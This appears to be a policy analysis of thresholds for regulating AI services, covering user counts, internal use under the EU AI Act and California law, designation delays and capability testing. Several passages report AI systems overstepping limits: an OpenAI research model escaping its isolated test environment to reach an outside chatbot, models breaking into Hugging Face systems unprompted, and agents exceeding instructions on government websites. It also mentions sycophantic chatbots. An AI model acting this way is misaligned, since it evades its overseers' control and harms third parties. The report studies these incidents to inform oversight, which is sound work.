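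Nobody knows how many people the April update harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists looking for examples cannot establish how often such crises occur or what would have happened without the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in April 2025, have sued OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. By February 2026 a court had coordinated several mental health cases against the company into one Californian proceeding, and OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment.

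### Does harm grow with use?

In March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the two best-known studies of chatbot use and well-being. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people who used it daily. ChatGPT's humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the direction of this link but not its size.

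The link may not be causal, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Some OpenAI employees thought the research was too small and not rigorously designed, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. It was too small to study suicide, because at a rate of 0.15%, a group of 981 would include only one or two people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

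The studies also concern how much each person uses a chatbot, which a user threshold doesn't measure. If heavy use is the problem, a law should probably consider hours of use as well as the number of users. Average use doesn't show how many people are heavy users. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). With 10 million teenage users, 2% would still be 200,000 people.

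Reach can also grow while harm falls. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its updates had cut inadequate answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If that improvement lasted and the share of users in distress stayed the same, ChatGPT would still give about half as many inadequate answers as before after growing from 800 million to 1.2 billion users (1.5 × 0.35 = 0.53). But commercial pressure can push the rate up again. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If a company grows by making its chatbot more flattering, both the number of users and the rate of harm may rise.

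Outside tests give a less favourable picture of the safeguards. Testers for the nonprofit Common Sense Media discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert (Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*). OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts long enough for alerts to activate, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, a teenager in crisis on the first day would go unnoticed. The tests do not measure how many teenagers come to harm.

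### Should some duties apply at any size?

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has no user threshold, because a child who confides in a chatbot is no safer when the chatbot has few users. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Such a law covers a service like Character.AI from its first user, and a new owner cannot drop the legal requirements as it could a voluntary policy.

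The usual reply is that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If compliance costs $50,000 a year, a start-up with 2,000 users pays $25 per user, while a service with 20 million pays a quarter of a cent. Some start-ups would close or never launch, including a few that might have been safer than the large services.

This is a good argument against requiring every small firm to pay for an independent audit, but a weak one against requiring a chatbot to give out a crisis number. A duty to measure distress among users also makes little sense for a tiny service. At a rate of 0.15%, an app with 2,000 users would expect three cases a week, but the count could vary from zero to seven by chance alone. Its developer could instead run a standard set of test conversations before launch.

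With duties based on product type, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a companion. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but its estimate that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment implies 1.2 million people a week, some of whom also showed signs of suicidal planning. A narrow definition of companion products could leave all of these users unprotected by those duties.

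The better design is to apply basic protections at any size and add measurement and staged releases as a service grows. 45 million users is far too high a threshold for these additions. A service with 1 million users and a weekly rate of 0.15% would have about 1,500 cases each week, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%, apart from detection errors.

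## Restricted release, internal use and fast growth: what a user count misses or sees late

Even a threshold of 1,000 users would not cover a powerful model that a company offers to a few approved organisations or keeps for its own staff. If an app grows very quickly, most of its users may arrive before any duties begin.

### Mythos and Fable: one model with two sets of users

In spring 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use its Claude Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a disruptive model. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

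Since June, Anthropic has offered the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When it launched the first pair, Anthropic described Mythos as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. It also acknowledged that Fable's safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A team that looks for security flaws full time would probably trigger them far more often, which is a good reason to offer a second version.

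No user threshold discussed so far would have covered Mythos in the spring. Its users were a handful of organisations, far fewer than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII of the AI Act or the 45 million people in the Digital Services Act.

Now that Fable exists, Mythos's user count depends on whether the law counts users per service or per model. Mythos still has few users as a service, but a per-model count should probably include Fable's users too, because the European Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as a single model.

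Combining the two makes sense even for misuse. Suppose Fable has 10 million users, Mythos has 10,000, and one person in 100,000 in each group wants help with a cyberattack. On average, that is 100 people on Fable and 0.1 on Mythos. If Fable's safeguards stop 99% of them, one person still gets help, which is ten times the expected number for Mythos. The two releases are equally risky only if the safeguards stop 99.9%. Anthropic's vetting should reduce the risk from Mythos further, although someone who stole an approved account would bypass the vetting.

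But the two releases need different precautions. Fable needs safeguards that work for millions of strangers, while Mythos needs careful vetting of users and secure accounts. Theft of the model's parameters would be equally serious no matter how many people used either version.

A count of direct users also leaves out people who depend on those users. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 included infrastructure providers. If one of them used it to repair a payment system and the repair failed, millions of people who had never used Mythos could be unable to make payments.

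A user threshold rewards a company for restricting access, which is often the safer choice, but the company alone then decides which users to approve and how closely to monitor them.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a test environment meant to isolate it. 千龙网 reports that the model reached a public chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

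OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since removed live internet access from frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

This event could not have shown up in any count of outside users, because the model had none. The pause would not have changed OpenAI's published user numbers either, because ChatGPT and the public API kept running.

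Counting employees would hardly help, because one researcher can start thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) and still count as one user.

The people and companies at risk may not be users either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, although nobody had told them to target the company. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI also warned US federal agencies about agents that had gone beyond their instructions on government websites over the summer. According to 千龙网, Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents during outside safety tests, and two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

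Internal use also matters because developers often have their strongest models before anyone else does. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

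### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question and examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

The EU AI Act applies to an AI system if its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but to a general-purpose model only if the provider places it on the market. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's "own use in the Union".

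*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) treats "placing on the market" as external deployment and "putting into service" as internal deployment, and applies both phrases to models as well as systems. But Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act uses "putting into service" only for systems, so this reading doesn't settle whether the Act covers models used only internally.

Pistillo suggests two other ways to include models. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include use for "internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that the phrase naturally means this.

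The second argument is stronger. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model that writes code or runs experiments needs tools, permissions and access to computers, so it will normally be part of a system.

However, Recital 97 contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that summarises staff meetings clearly fits this exception. An agent that helps design the company's next commercial model is a harder case, because the company could probably have designed the model without it, though more slowly. If "essential" means indispensable, the exception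 could cover much of the internal use that worries researchers most.

The Act also has two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

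Pistillo draws that line by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. A small model that researchers train to study deception would be scientific research, while work on using chips more efficiently would be product research. The analogy is only a rough guide, because some pure science is done on a very large scale, as at CERN, and a discovery about how models learn can be used in a product the following year.

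The table applies Pistillo's reading to four cases.

| Internal use | Does the AI Act probably apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing a new model | No | Article 2(8) excludes work before deployment |
| A model built only for a scientific experiment | No | Article 2(6) excludes scientific research |
| A coding agent for staff in an EU office | Yes | The company has put a system into service for its own use in the EU |
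| The same agent in California, with results sent to EU staff | Arguably | The Act covers systems whose output someone uses in the EU |

OpenAI's September incident seems to belong in the first row, because it happened during testing. That could change if the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market. The Act's stricter tier requires providers to assess systemic risks over a model's whole life, including later development.

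Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would produce an odd result, because the Act would cover a company's narrow internal tools but not its most capable models. This is a good reason to change or clarify the text, but a weaker reason to read the current text broadly, since lawmakers may have been thinking only of products.

### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

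These duties don't depend on users, so they can cover a model the company never releases. But SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds still apply, so a company could use a very capable but efficiently trained model internally without reporting on it.

A quarterly summary is also too slow for an incident that lasts minutes. SB 53 requires faster reports of critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only in some circumstances. The September event might therefore have appeared only in a later summary, if at all.

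### How long did ChatGPT's designation take?

For products that do reach the public, a user threshold works late. The total delay is the sum of four stages:

delay = averaging + reporting + decision + compliance

The first two dates for ChatGPT search are estimates because OpenAI publishes only six-month averages. The average rose from 41.3 million monthly users in the six months ending March 2025 to 120.4 million in the next six, or about 19.5% a month if users grew at a constant rate. At that rate, monthly users passed 45 million in late January 2025, and the six-month average passed it in April. If the service instead gained the same number of users each month, both dates would be at most about two weeks earlier.

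| Stage | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Monthly use passes 45 million, late January 2025 | Six-month average passes 45 million, by the end of April 2025 | 3 |
| Reporting | End of April 2025 | OpenAI publishes the figure, 22 October 2025 | 6 |
| Decision | 22 October 2025 | Designation, 31 August 2026 | 10 |
| Compliance | 31 August 2026 | Extra duties begin, January 2027 | 4 |
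| Total | | | 23 |

ChatGPT search has recently grown by about 2.6% a month. If that rate continues, it will have about 217 million monthly users in the EU when the duties begin. That is 172 million more than when it passed the threshold 23 months earlier, or average growth of about 7% a month.

Until the extra duties begin, these users have only the protection of the Digital Services Act's general duties for search engines.

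### An app that grows as fast as DeepSeek's

DeepSeek's rise to the top of the US App Store doesn't show how many users it had, so this example uses a hypothetical app that gains 60 million EU users in its first month and keeps them.

If the months before launch count as zero, the app's six-month average is 10 million after one month and 40 million after four, and passes 45 million only after five. If the company then publishes at once and the Commission decides in about two months, as it did for Amazon's store, the duties begin 11 months after launch (5 + 0 + 2 + 4). If publication takes another six months and the decision takes ten, they begin 25 months after launch.

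An earlier deadline would have covered ChatGPT search while it was much smaller. This app gains all its users within a month, so an earlier deadline could only shorten the time they spend without the extra protections.

The app might also lose many of its users before its six-month average reaches 45 million. If it has 60 million users for three months and 20 million after that, the average never rises above 40 million, and the Act's extra duties would never apply.

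### Could better counting shorten the delay?

Monthly reporting would have cut about five months from ChatGPT's 23. It would add little cost for a large company that already tracks its users, but more for small services that would need a new way to remove duplicates and bots from their counts.

A faster rule could use the latest month instead of a six-month average and require a decision within two months. With monthly reporting, the total delay would fall to about seven months. OpenAI's duties would then have begun around the end of August 2025. Because ChatGPT search was growing fast, it already had roughly 130 million users by then, nearly three times the threshold. A single-month test would also cover services that were popular only briefly.

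The decision took longest, mainly over whether a chatbot could be a search engine, and had little to do with counting users. The Commission should be able to decide faster on the next chatbot that searches the web.

Forecasts would let the Commission start earlier. OpenAI's average user count had risen from 11.2 million to 41.3 million by March 2025. A forecast that assumed the same growth rate would have predicted 152 million for the next half-year. The actual figure was 120.4 million, so the forecast would have been 26% too high but would have correctly predicted that OpenAI would cross the threshold. The same method would then have predicted 351 million for the following half-year, more than double the actual 159.1 million.

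Such forecasts are good enough to start a legal assessment but not to set a fee or decide which safeguards a service needs. A company might also predict low growth to avoid attention. The Commission could deal with that by comparing each forecast with the company's past figures.

### Should some duties begin at launch?

Provisional duties at launch would remove the delay. China's filing rules already apply before a service has users, though they also check political content. Lighter rules could require a short risk assessment and a staged release plan, and could lapse after a year if the service stayed small.

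Most of the cost would fall on services that never become popular. If 1,000 AI services launch in a year, each needs a €20,000 assessment and five pass the threshold, companies spend €20 million in total, €19.9 million of it on services that stay below the threshold.

A regulator could limit the duty to companies that already run a very large service or have trained a model above the compute threshold. Such companies can promote a new product to huge numbers of existing customers. The narrower duty would cost much less, but it would have missed DeepSeek, which had no designated service and probably trained R1 with less than 10^25 operations.

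### Counting the computing power that runs a model

Another trigger could be the amount of computing power a company uses to run its models, as opposed to training them. A big advantage of this measure over a user count is that it includes internal use.

Suppose an app generates 10,000 tokens of text a day for each of its 45 million users, or 450 billion tokens a day in total. At the developer, 1,000 employees each run 50 agents around the clock, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, which comes to 216 billion tokens a day. If both groups use the same model, the internal work takes roughly half as much computing power as the app, although it has only 1,000 users.

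Companies also have to rent or build this capacity in advance, so a regulator could learn about a large launch before it happened. Much of the information would have to come from data centres and the companies that host models. OpenAI already wants governments to require hosting companies to secure their systems, and such rules could come with a duty to report large amounts of computing.

Computing power is still a crude measure of either reach or danger. A video app needs far more of it per user than a text chatbot. More efficient software can halve the computing power a service needs for the same number of users. A model that runs on people's phones would not appear in the figures. Cloud customers may also regard their usage as a trade secret. The measure would work best as a reason to ask a company what it is running and for whom.

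### Capability tests for unreleased models

Capability tests suit restricted and internal models better than user counts do, because companies can run them before anyone outside has access. OpenAI already uses such tests voluntarily. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A model that meets this threshold can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

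That finding required stronger safeguards, however many people would use Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, notes that its voluntary rules do not depend on legal compute thresholds either.

Tests can miss problems, however. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests. Developers should therefore test a model before using it internally, but they still need to monitor it closely during that use.

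Testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. Any law that requires such tests should also require secure places to run them.

OpenAI supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. But if a company uses a model internally for two months before release, a government test in the final week comes after most of that use. For testing to come first, the law would have to define deployment to include use by the developer's own staff.

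OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes mandatory safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody has seen before.

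The main burdens are the need for expert staff and the lost time. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks and left its products running, so the company probably lost little revenue directly. A longer compulsory pause would be harder to accept if competitors in other countries could keep training. A company that writes its own tests and judges the results also has a conflict of interest, so outside evaluators would need access to models that the company may never sell.
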